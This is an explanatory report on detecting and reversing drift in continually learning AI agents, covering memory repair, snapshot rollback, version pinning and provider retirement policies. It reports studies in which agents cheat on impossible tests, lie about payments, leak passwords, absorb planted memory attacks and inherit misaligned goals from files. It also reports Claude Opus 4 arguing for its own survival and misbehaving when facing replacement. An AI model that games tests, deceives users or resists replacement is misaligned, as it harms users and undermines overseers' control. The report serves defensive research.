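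Part of the trouble is that agents write notes that are too broad. Liang and colleagues count a note as too broad if it covers situations in which the original exchange does not justify the behaviour. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction.

Agents also overgeneralise when they read. Agents given the raw transcript of the chore still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of episodes, even though a transcript can't be broader than the exchange it records. More careful note-writing would therefore solve only part of the problem, and reviewing the notes by eye may not solve the rest, because a note's breadth didn't consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions.

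Other dispositions changed too. When users asked for kindness after a painful event, the resulting notes later made Sonnet 5 prefer the user's weaker poem in 84% of pairs, up from 52.5%. Agents also wrote notes while rightly correcting outdated software tests. On a benchmark whose tests an honest agent can't pass, these notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%, though Fable 5's rate barely changed. Liang and colleagues chose tasks outside the notes' proper scope and loaded the notes automatically, so these rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

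Notes in an agent's memory can cause harmful change even when they aren't about a user's wishes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that collected strategies from its own past work. With those strategies in memory, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

### Testing snapshots of a growing memory

An operator also needs to know how the risk changes over months of normal work. Counting harmful replies over time is misleading, as Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the American energy company Enron, covering January 2000 to August 2001. The emails became more frequent and more sensitive as Enron headed for collapse. Violations, such as leaks of private information, mounted up both for this agent and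 for one without memory, which earlier emails couldn't have influenced.

The building firm could make the same mistake if its suppliers were angrier in June than in March. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of the incoming emails, Al-Tawaha and colleagues keep the test questions fixed:

1. Build the agent's memory from the first *ℓ* emails and save a snapshot.
2. Give the agent a fixed set of 40 test emails with that snapshot in read-only mode, so that the tests don't become memories themselves.
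3. Give the same emails to the same model with no memory.
4. Blame memory for a violation only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without it is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.

The violation rate at length *ℓ* is the share of test emails that meet all the conditions in the last step. The researchers measured it every 200 emails for eight ways of organising memory. Besides Enron, they used two invented offices (a medical practice and a university registrar) with about 4,000 emails each.

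| Emails | Type of memory | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented offices | Searches widely through old material | Rises to about 30–50% |
| Invented offices | Mostly recalls recent messages | Stays flat, often at 10–20% |
| Enron | Various | About 5–15%, also rising with length |

These rates are too high to use as estimates for a real office. The researchers picked test emails that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, although randomly chosen emails showed the same rise at lower rates. The automatic judge also attributed too many violations to memory. A person checked a sample and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labeled memory-induced. For the registrar, the confirmed share was 29%, so a reported rate of 40% might actually be about 12%.

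Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't depend on how much is in memory, and that the upward trend is therefore real. This is probably true of most of the errors. But one common error was to mistake a student's own record for somebody else's, and an agent can repeat a stored record only after storing it. This error could therefore become more common as memory fills, which would account for some of the measured rise.

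Many of the violations are mistakes about which information belongs where. In one, the memory program summarised two employees' severance pay, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. This isn't clearly value drift, since the agent may have been as willing as ever to be accurate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how repeated summarising can distort facts a little each time, and how the errors persist and accumulate. It proposes checking each summary for consistency before it enters memory, but this hasn't been tested by Lam, Li and colleagues.

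A second experiment, by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, comes closer to a change in disposition. They tested agents that can use a computer's files and accounts, on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. In each test, the agent's memory contained a note on how to do a job, and following the note would expose passwords. The researchers varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated material around the note, from nothing to 20,000 tokens. Violations increased with the amount in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's violation rates reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, and no agent pointed out the danger. There were only 20 test jobs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a note that was fairly safe when it was saved could become more dangerous as harmless notes accumulate after it.

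### Why there may be no clean date

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also rebuilt the memories from the same emails in random order. For several types of memory, violations still rose steeply with the amount stored. The main exception was a tree-shaped memory, whose violation rate dropped substantially after shuffling. The risk therefore came mostly from how much the agent had accumulated, and less from the order.

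If the risk grows with every few hundred emails, a developer will have trouble choosing the last clean snapshot to restore, because no particular day separates clean snapshots from contaminated ones. Older snapshots are safer largely because they are smaller. As with gradual drift in the weights, bisection can only find where the violation rate crosses a chosen limit. After the rollback, memory grows again, and similar work should bring the risk back in about the same time.

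For this kind of problem, changing how the assistant uses its memory may work better than repeatedly restoring that memory. The firm could let the assistant search only the records of the supplier it is writing to, or have it rely mainly on recent messages. The flat rate with short-term memory suggests that this would help, though the assistant would lose access to some useful older knowledge.

A single bad note, such as "confirm payment to close the thread", was written on a specific date, say 10 April. The developer can test whether that note is responsible by removing it from a copy of the June memory and rerunning the payment questions. If the false assurances stop, the note is at least a necessary part of the cause.

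### Tracing drift to particular notes

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. Before each action, the agent retrieves four memories. The program saves the agent's state at that point and runs the agent from there twice, once with the memories unchanged and once with one memory rewritten to remove any suspicious instruction. It then checks whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack or a rule violation, or allowed a failed task to succeed. It repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result.

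Comparing outcomes can expose a harmful memory that looks normal. In one example, an agent that books flights had an odd-looking memory that turned out to be harmless and a routine-looking one that directed payments to an attacker's address. Only rewriting the routine-looking memory prevented the theft of the user's login details.

Running every comparison during live work would take too long, so Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the results from the task, the agent's recent steps and the memories. With this model, the whole defence adds about 1.5 seconds per task. On the hardest of three benchmarks, about 4% of retrieved memories caused drift when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The trained model caught 55% of these memories at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, caught 40%.

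Those figures imply that only about one in five flagged memories caused drift. That is accurate enough to decide what a person should examine first, but too unreliable for automatic deletion. DriftGuard instead rewrites flagged memories, which does less damage when the flag is wrong. Rewriting cut the success rate of attacks that plant memories to stay dormant until a certain topic comes up from 77.4% to 3.3% on one benchmark, and raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 11.5% to 56.1%.

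All these tests used memories that attackers had planted. Nobody has shown that the trained model would detect the harmless-looking notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments. But after an alarm, the building firm's developer has time to use the slower, more reliable method of removing notes and comparing the results.

That method also tests only one memory at a time, a limitation Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two notes both advise confirming payments. If either is removed, the other keeps the assistant lying, so both appear harmless. The developer should therefore also remove related notes as a group, such as everything about payments. If the sheer amount of material is causing the lying, there may be no particular note responsible.

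### Restoring the whole memory

When nobody can identify the responsible notes, the developer can restore an earlier version of the entire memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, built on Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. Whenever the agent writes to memory, the system adds the change to an event log, saves a snapshot of the whole memory and moves a pointer to the new version. The agent can read only the version at the pointer. To roll back, the system loads an old snapshot and moves the pointer to it. The snapshots take up storage, but the system doesn't have to rerun the log to rebuild an old state.

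An operator can choose a version by its identifier or describe it in ordinary language, for example by asking to undo the update about a certain trip. For such requests, the system searches short descriptions of every change, once by their words and once by their meaning. It combines the two rankings by giving each version the score

1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

A version that comes third in both rankings scores 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for a version that comes first in one ranking and tenth in the other. The formula favours versions that rank well in both searches. Another model then reorders the best candidates.

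Even so, the system usually picks the wrong version. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations, it found exactly the right version in 20.5% of cases and came within two versions in 31.2%. On MemoryAgentBench, Su and colleagues give the exact-match rate as 33.4% in their table but 39.4% in their text. The test requests contained no dates or version numbers, which made the task harder than it would be for the building firm. A developer who knows that the payment note appeared on 10 April should select the version by its identifier instead of searching for it.

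Su and colleagues also tested whether an agent can behave as if later events had never happened. After the agent takes in a whole conversation, the system restores an earlier version of its memory, and the agent must answer questions as of that earlier point. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on LoCoMo, where 100 is a perfect match with the correct answers.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent to act as if rolled back, without changing its memory | 2.3 |
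| Give it the full history and tell it to ignore the later part | 19.3 |
| Give it only the passages most relevant to the question | 28.9 |
| Restore the earlier memory with ChronoMem | 36.1 |

Telling an agent to forget something is clearly a poor substitute for removing it. But a score of 36.1 is still low. Some of the errors probably come from the search, which chose the version the agent answered from, and others from the limits of a small model. The test also concerns facts, so it can't show whether a restored agent has recovered its earlier dispositions.

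ChronoMem deletes all later versions after a rollback, to keep the history in a single line. A firm investigating drift would lose evidence such as the June snapshot, which shows what the assistant was reading when it misled suppliers. Without that snapshot, the developer can't run new tests on that memory, look for useful notes to bring back, or reverse a mistaken rollback. Such mistakes will be common if people rely on a search that is wrong most of the time. The event log might allow someone to rebuild the lost versions, but it is safer to copy the current memory elsewhere before restoring anything. Branching histories could preserve both lines, but Su and colleagues leave them to future work.

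Restoring notes carries a smaller risk for agents that search them through a separate index. ChronoMem restores the notes first and then tries to update the index, but the update may fail and leave deleted notes searchable. The developer should search for a few deleted notes afterwards to check that the agent can no longer find them.

### Repairing only what a faulty note influenced

Restoring the whole memory also removes sound notes written since the snapshot. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to avoid this by tracing what a faulty memory affected. Their method works as follows:

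1. While the agent works, record which memories, tool results and earlier conclusions it used at each step, and which new memories it wrote. These links form a graph.
2. Once someone has identified a faulty memory, follow the links forward and mark everything that may depend on it. Coming later in time isn't enough to count as dependent.
3. Keep a marked item if it has independent support, meaning at least one source that the fault didn't reach.
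4. Delete the faulty memory. Quarantine any unsupported memory that repeats a detail found only in the faulty one, so that auditors can read it but the agent can't.
5. Replay only the affected steps that the agent needs for a corrected answer.

In one test, a customer-support agent had correctly noted a refund period of 30 days. While updating its summary, it changed this to 45 days, and the error reached 21 items in the graph. The method deleted the faulty summary, reran the update and got 30 days. It kept four later notes that were linked to the error but also had sound support. Deleting every memory the agent had retrieved left it with an incomplete answer, and erasing the whole memory removed the support history it needed.

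Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 150 cases with planted faults, using GPT-4o. A case counts as recovered if the agent's new answer is correct. To measure recurrence, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent, asked the last question again, and counted how many recovered cases failed. The "still correct" column is calculated from their recovery and recurrence rates.

| Method | Recovered | Recurrence | Still correct | Model calls per case |
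|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, but replay most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair gave the most correct answers straight away, but the repair planned by a language model left more cases correct on the second attempt. Replaying most of the steps did best, but needed about four times as many model calls. The ranking depends on the model. The same calculation gives dependency-guided repair 67% against 66% with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 62% against 49% with Qwen3.6-27B.

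Most of the recurrence came from outdated memories that the agent should have replaced. In those cases, 78.1% of the recovered answers failed the second time. A likely reason is that deleting an old fact doesn't add the current one, and a narrow replay may skip the step that would have written it. For a firm that relies on the repaired memory every day, the broader replay seems worth the extra work.

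The results also provide little evidence about quarantine, because the method never used it in these 150 cases. Of the 143 later memories possibly linked to a fault, 141 counted as independently supported. The support rule is lenient, since one unaffected source is enough even if it backs only part of the memory.

The method also started with a list of every faulty memory. In a real incident, someone has to find those memories first, and DriftGuard's results suggest that even a good detector would miss many. The links must also be complete, because if the agent used a note without recording that use, the repair can't trace the error past that point.

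### Three repairs of the same notes

Suppose the building firm's assistant wrote the payment rule on 10 April, and the only faulty entries in its memory are that rule and those derived from it. The firm can delete the rule, repair everything linked to it, or restore the snapshot from 9 April.

| Note | Delete the rule | Selective repair | Restore 9 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April: "Hartley's wants orders as spreadsheets" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
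| 10 April: "Confirm payment to close the thread" | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| 24 April, weekly summary: "Send Hartley's spreadsheets; confirm payment to close threads" | Kept, with the rule in it | Rewritten without the rule | Removed |
| 28 April: "Mason's March invoice is paid" (false, taken from the assistant's own email) | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| 5 May: "Mason's has moved to Leeds" | Kept | Kept | Lost |
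| 20 May: "Phone to check any new bank details" | Kept | Kept | Lost |

Deleting the rule takes a few seconds but leaves a copy in the weekly summary, so the assistant would probably keep behaving as before. The false statement about Mason's invoice also remains, and could mislead the assistant even if it had become perfectly honest.

Selective repair gives the best results in the table, but only if the firm applies a stricter rule than Wang and colleagues do. Their method would keep the weekly summary unchanged because the sound note about spreadsheets counts as independent support for it. Under a stricter rule, the developer would have to check each statement in the summary separately.

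Restoring the 9 April snapshot removes all three bad notes, even if nobody has worked out how they are connected. But it also removes Mason's new address and the telephone checks.

Because people can read the notes, the developer can combine these approaches. The developer saves a copy of the June memory, restores the 9 April snapshot, and then copies back the later notes that someone has checked against a source other than the assistant, such as Mason's letterhead. Notes that nobody can confirm stay in the saved copy. This takes more work than loading a snapshot, but far less than replaying two months of training.

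Liang and colleagues' experiments showed that accurate notes can still be unsafe. Where an instruction's limits are missing, the developer should add them, for example by changing "no need to confirm" to "no need to confirm routine delivery dates". The developer should then put the payment questions to the assistant with the new memory loaded in read-only mode, and to the same model with no memory for comparison.

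### Actions already taken

Repairing the agent's memory cannot recall the forty emails with false payment dates. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean straying from the task during a single job. It distinguishes cases where the agent has only read information from cases where it has also written, meaning that it has changed something outside itself. If the agent has only read, and a passing error caused the drift, it can go back to an earlier step and try again. If it has sent money or changed a database, going back leaves those changes in place.

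They define a write as irreversible if the agent has no operation that would restore the earlier state using the information it has during recovery. Under this definition, whether the agent can undo a change depends partly on its records. Suppose the assistant replaced a supplier's bank details in May and noted the old account number only in its memory. Restoring the April snapshot would delete that note and make the change irreversible for the assistant. The developer should therefore list everything the assistant has changed before restoring its memory.

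El Hamraoui and colleagues train a small model to work backwards through an agent's steps, find the changes the agent made and sort them into reversible and irreversible. For now, their framework passes the case to a person if the agent has changed anything, and they leave automatic correction to later work. The building firm also needs a person to compare the forty emails with the bank records and write to the suppliers who received a false date.

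The restored assistant won't remember sending those emails. When a supplier mentions a promise from 3 June, the assistant may deny it or make up an explanation. It needs a carefully worded note about the incident. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, some users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down. The notes from those conversations made Opus 4.7 find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without notes. A note such as "never trust a claim that a payment has gone out" could similarly make the assistant dispute payments that did go out. A list of the affected threads, with the correct dates, is safer.

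### Copies outside the restored memory

The mailbox still contains the assistant's false assurances. When the restored version reads an old thread before replying, it may take them for facts and save them as new notes. El Hamraoui and colleagues describe the same problem with a malicious document that stays in a mailbox after a rollback, which the agent will read again unless it also has a record of what went wrong. The firm can reduce the risk by marking the forty emails as incorrect in the mailbox.

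Other files can have the same effect. When Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) removed the memory tool in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, goals that deliberately misaligned agents had left in ordinary files still influenced later agents in 11% of runs.

Restoring a shared memory store doesn't change the private copies that other agents have made. An agent may have read the payment rule in May and saved it in different words, so a search for the original sentence would miss it. A record of where each note came from would help, but only if it covers all the agents. Otherwise, the developer has to put the payment questions to every agent that had access to the notes.

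The weekly retraining may also have carried the rule into the weights, so that the June model confirms payments without needing the note.

The developer can find out where the habit is now by testing different combinations of weights and notes. Running the March weights with the June notes shows what the notes can do without the later training, while running the June weights with an empty memory shows what the training has left behind. If the June weights still misreport payments with an empty memory, cleaning the notes won't be enough, and the developer has to restore or repair the weights too. If the false assurances appear only when the June weights and June notes are combined, restoring the notes should stop them for now. However, the June weights would still be more susceptible to such notes than the March weights were, so another careless note could bring the problem back.

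## Running and maintaining many pinned versions

A rollback requires an old version that still exists and hardware to run it on. Storing the model file is cheap, but keeping the version ready for immediate use costs far more. A firm that rents its model may also find that the provider has withdrawn the old version.

### Storing a version and keeping it ready

Suppose the building firm's assistant runs on a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a checkpoint takes up 1 terabyte (TB), so the 66 daily checkpoints in the earlier calculation need 66 TB. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them all costs about $1,300 a month.

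The model has to be loaded into the memory of accelerators, the chips that run neural networks, to answer questions. If each chip holds 192 GB, one copy needs at least six chips, and eight leaves some room for the conversations. Keeping all 66 versions loaded would take 528 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, that would cost nearly $1.2 million a month, even if most versions never received a question. A single loaded version would cost about $17,500 a month.

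The prices are only illustrative, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes preserving weights as low-cost, but says the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. An operator can therefore store almost every version and keep only one or two old ones loaded.

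A stored version takes time to bring back. Reading 1 TB takes under two minutes at 10 GB per second and about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second. Finding eight free chips may take longer.

Replay needs larger files because the developer must also restore the optimizer state. For each weight, this state commonly includes two running averages and a more precise copy, at four bytes each. That comes to 12 TB per checkpoint and 792 TB for all 66. The developer could save these larger files only once a week, but might then have to repeat up to six extra days of training.

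### Shared models and stored differences

If each of ten million users has a personal version with 66 saved adapters of 100 MB each, the adapters take up 66 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 TB). At the same storage price, that costs about $1.3 million a month, or 13 cents per user. Saving full copies of the model instead would take 10,000 times as much space. Keeping only eight adapters per user, spaced by age, reduces the total to 8 petabytes and the monthly cost to less than two cents per user.

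Adapters also make old versions cheaper to run, because the chips hold one copy of the underlying model and add the right adapter for each request. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a single chip, raising the number of available adapters from 5 to 2,000 reduced the requests it could answer per second by only about 5%.

If training has changed all the weights, the developer can store only each version's difference from a shared base model. *BitDelta* (2024) stores one bit per weight, recording whether it went up or down, and one number per matrix for the typical size of the change. This cut the memory needed to serve several fine-tuned models more than tenfold, with little loss on ordinary benchmarks. For the trillion-parameter model, a one-bit difference would take 125 GB, so 66 versions would fit in about 9 TB instead of 66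 TB.

A model rebuilt from a compressed version isn't exactly the one that passed the safety tests. A disposition might depend on small differences that the compression rounds away, so the developer should test the compressed version separately and keep the original, uncompressed file in storage.

Versions that share a base also depend on it. If the developer replaces the base, all 660 million saved adapters become useless unless somebody keeps the old base.

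### What a version name guarantees

A firm that rents a model has no copy of its own, so it requests a version by name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model, while a pinned name always refers to the same version.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) show how much can change behind an alias. They studied how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, and a dated version of GPT-5 graded each reply for faults, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion, and for good conduct, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They compared their October 2025 results with an earlier project's August results, using the same 14 opening prompts.

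In August, the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. Results for the GPT-4o alias stayed roughly level, which makes it less likely that a change in the test procedure caused the reversal. The exact ratios are uncertain because the tests used 14 conversations per model and a simulated user, and the comparison can't show what OpenAI changed. The behaviour improved in this case, but a customer relying on the August tests would have had no more warning if it had got worse.

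Researchers had noticed the problem as early as 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. They could compare the two because OpenAI still offered both under separate names. As Kaplan notes, they also asked the same version twice, and its answers disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other, so noise alone couldn't explain such a large drop.

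A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected an existing name to it, even though that name contained the older preview's date, 25 March. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* described undated names as aliases that usually moved to a new version within a week of its release. But Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that, since the Claude 4.6 generation, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one fixed set of weights, and any update gets a new name.

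A model can behave differently even when its weights are fixed. Anthropic warns that it may change the software around a model, including the safety classifiers and the way the system picks each word, and that this occasionally causes minor differences. Bigger changes to the surrounding system can cause large differences. OpenAI presented the GPT-4o alias as a way to evaluate the model in ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where the model suggested outside help 40 times as often. A developer who wants to reproduce the March assistant therefore has to save its instructions, filters and settings along with the model's name, and test the whole system again after restoring it.

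### How long providers keep a version available

The three largest American providers differ in how much warning they give before retiring a model and in what happens to a customer who misses the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of retirement dates, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also gives the earliest possible retirement date for most models still in use, usually a year after release.

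| Provider | Names that stay fixed | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement | Promise to keep the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity | None in its retirement policy |
| Anthropic | Every model ID, but not the older aliases | At least 60 days | Fail | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime |
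| Google | "Stable" models, which "usually don't change" | At least 2 weeks for previews; varies for stable models | Often go to a newer model; on Google Cloud, typically fail | None in its lifecycle rules |

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. It gave GPT-5 exactly six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. It gave the dated GPT-4o snapshots three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and didn't explain why the minimum didn't apply.

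Fine-tuned versions of an OpenAI model also shut down when the base model does. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform. If the building firm's developer used that platform, after that date the developer could not rerun the training there to replace old checkpoints lost when OpenAI shut down their base model.

Google recommends stable models for most production use and gives two weeks' notice by email before moving its "latest" aliases. But a stable name may not last long. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, the same will happen to Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after its general release. Both names will have lasted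 less than the 65 days that the daily checkpoints cover.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted much longer but ended abruptly. In September 2026 Google restricted it to existing users to preserve capacity, and expected to keep serving it until further notice. On 2 November Google announced the model's retirement, and Releasebot reports that requests for it began going to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December.

Rerouting keeps a customer's software running, which is convenient for a shop's product descriptions but risky for an agent that handles payments. The firm's assistant would keep answering under the old name, using a model the firm had not tested. An error would stop the work, but somebody would notice. Google Cloud has separate rules, under which a retired name typically returns an error and new customers lose access a month earlier. In either case, the developer should log which model answered, if the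 provider reports it, and block the assistant when the model changes.

Preserved weights don't help a customer who can't run them. Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. A firm that needs to control whether it can return to an older version has to negotiate for continued access or choose a model with downloadable weights, which it can store and run for as long as it likes.

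In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. When researchers left it no other option, it sometimes turned to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic keeps the weights not only for customers' needs but also because it hopes that making retirement less final will give models less reason to act this way. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to follow them. Nobody has shown that these measures change how a model behaves when it faces replacement. If they do, they would matter for rollback too, since restoring the March version replaces the June one.

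### The work each old version creates

An old version needs new tests whenever people discover a new kind of failure. Kaplan's questionnaire and the harmful requests that go with it contain 395 prompts. Asking each one with reasoning on and off requires 790 answers per version, or 52,140 for 66 versions. If the developer also saved 66 memory snapshots and wanted to test every pairing of weights and memory, the total would exceed 3.4 million answers. A more practical plan is to thoroughly test the one or two combinations the developer would actually restore, and to test the rest only when an investigation requires it.

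Drift tests also depend on model versions. Kirgis and colleagues graded their conversations with a GPT-5 snapshot that appears to be one OpenAI will shut down on 11 December 2026. Anyone who repeats their comparison after that will need a different judge model and will have to regrade the old conversations with it before comparing them with new ones. For a long-running drift test, the developer should choose a judge with downloadable weights.

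Fixing a security flaw in the version in use doesn't fix it in the 66 stored versions. Their knowledge also goes out of date, so the firm should give any version it restores a current price list.

Changes to the tools around a model can break its old version. In September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a new version whose file commands had different names and inputs. The new agent edits a file by replacing selected lines, instead of rewriting the whole file as the old one did. Customers who run the tools on their own machines had to adapt their software, and the old agent shut down 18 days after the announcement. If the building firm had made such a change in May, the restored March assistant would call commands that no longer existed. Notes on using the new tools would confuse it further.

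Settings disappear in the same way. Anthropic removed three settings that control how random answers are from the 21 October 2026 version of its API, and its newer models had already rejected unusual values for them. A developer who tested the March version with one of these settings may not be able to test the June version under the same conditions.

Memory snapshots can also depend on an embedding model, which many agents use to find relevant notes. The model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from different models usually can't be compared, so if the provider retires the model, the developer must recompute the snapshot's lists before the agent can search it. Releasebot reports that customers didn't have to do this when Google redirected one embedding model to a replacement in November 2026, because the replacement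 produced compatible lists.

Stored weights may also retain personal data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course hosted on a European Union website, therefore recommends that operators either check an archived model for personal data or protect the model as carefully as the data itself, with encryption, restricted access and eventual deletion. Under this advice, cheap storage isn't enough reason to keep every version forever.

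### When going back is itself an attack

Software engineers treat an unexpected return to an old version as a possible attack. Suppose version 8 of a program fixes a security hole. An attacker who controls the network could send computers version 7 instead. Because version 7 carries the company's genuine signature, a computer that checks only signatures will install it and reopen the hole.

The Update Framework, a widely used specification for distributing software securely, prevents this with numbered lists. The company signs a list of its current files, and each new list has a higher number than the last. A computer stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower one. The lists also expire, so an attacker can't keep a computer on an old version by withholding newer lists. If the company wants to return to version 7, it signs a new list, with a higher number,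 that names the old file, and computers then install that file.

An AI operator can copy this arrangement by requiring a newly numbered order, signed by an authorised person, for every version change, including rollbacks. The system that loads the model would refuse an old checkpoint without such an order. The pointer that selects a memory snapshot needs the same protection.

Signatures don't help if an attacker can persuade the right person to order the rollback. Suppose a fraudster knows that the 1 May version still accepts forged bank details. The fraudster could send the June version emails designed to provoke false or hostile replies, wait for those replies to raise an alarm and prompt a rollback to the 1 May version, and then send a forgery.

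The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a list of known weaknesses for each stored version, with a safeguard for each one. Before returning the 1 May version to service, for instance, the firm would remove its permission to change bank details. Versions with weaknesses that no safeguard can cover should remain available for research, but the loading system should block their return to service.

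### Staged release, a warm fallback and rehearsals

In a staged release, an operator gives a new version to a small share of users first and increases the share only if the results stay good. The firm's developer could let each week's update handle a tenth of the suppliers for several days while the previous version serves the others. If the new version lies about payments, it reaches only that tenth. Running both versions at once also lets the developer distinguish a change in the assistant from a change in the suppliers, since a week in which suppliers are angrier affects both groups.

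Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for the fault to appear. The developer also has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI didn't do in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A system that learns continuously keeps changing after its trial ends, so passing the first stage is little evidence of how it will behave a month later. If the two versions being compared share a memory, the trial version's notes can influence the other version.

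A warm fallback is an earlier approved version that stays loaded and ready to take over. It doesn't need enough chips for all the work, because the developer could reserve enough for urgent threads and let routine orders wait while more chips start up. Sending the fallback a small share of real work every day helps reveal problems such as an expired password or a renamed tool before an emergency. But the fallback must not learn from that work, or it may drift too.

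*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends running old and new systems side by side before retiring a critical one. The same overlap gives the operator a chance to rehearse a return. A rehearsal for the building firm could go as follows:

1. Pick a stored version at random, load it on separate hardware and compare its checksum with the recorded one.
2. Restore the matching memory, instructions and tool settings, then apply any deletion requests made since.
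3. Ask the payment questions and have the assistant complete several ordinary jobs with copies of today's tools.
4. Switch a few live threads to it and back again.
5. Record how long each step took and what failed.

Returning to the new version deserves as much attention as switching to the old one. If the old version writes notes in a format the new one can't read, the firm may be unable to return after a false alarm. Timing the whole procedure also helps the firm decide whether to speed it up. If detection takes three days, reducing the switch from an hour to a minute hardly helps suppliers, but a switch that takes two days prolongs the harm considerably.

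### When users depend on a version

People adapt their work to a version and sometimes become attached to it, which can make the version harder to retire, as happened with GPT-4o. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August, when it launched GPT-5, but soon brought the older model back. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying subscribers preferred GPT-4o and had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. The company removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, but kept it available to developers through the API.

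When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of daily users still chose it, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so if a third of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be more than 250,000 people.

Some of what these users missed in GPT-4o may have been a fault. In ChatGPT itself, Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much bad behaviour per reply from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. The two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. People who talked to GPT-4o for hours were therefore likely to get fewer of these suggestions when they might have needed them. Still, preferring a warmer style or a familiar way of brainstorming isn't evidence of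 harm, and because the study used simulated users, it can't show how many real users were at risk.

Reliance on a version makes it harder to roll back as well as to retire. By June the firm's staff have stopped keeping their own list of delivery rules because they rely on the assistant for them. Restoring the March version leaves the firm with no record of the rules. Suppliers may also have grown used to quick reassurance and find the honest March version less pleasant. If the developer counts complaints after the rollback, the correction could look like a mistake.

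An operator can make either change easier by announcing a date, letting people try the replacement while the old version still works, and helping them copy what they need. Closing the old version to new users, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, keeps more people from coming to depend on it. When a version is harming people, there may be no time for these steps. The operator should then withdraw it at once and explain why. It can bring back the useful parts of the old style once somebody has separated them from the fault.

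### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An assistant that writes to building suppliers probably wouldn't count. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

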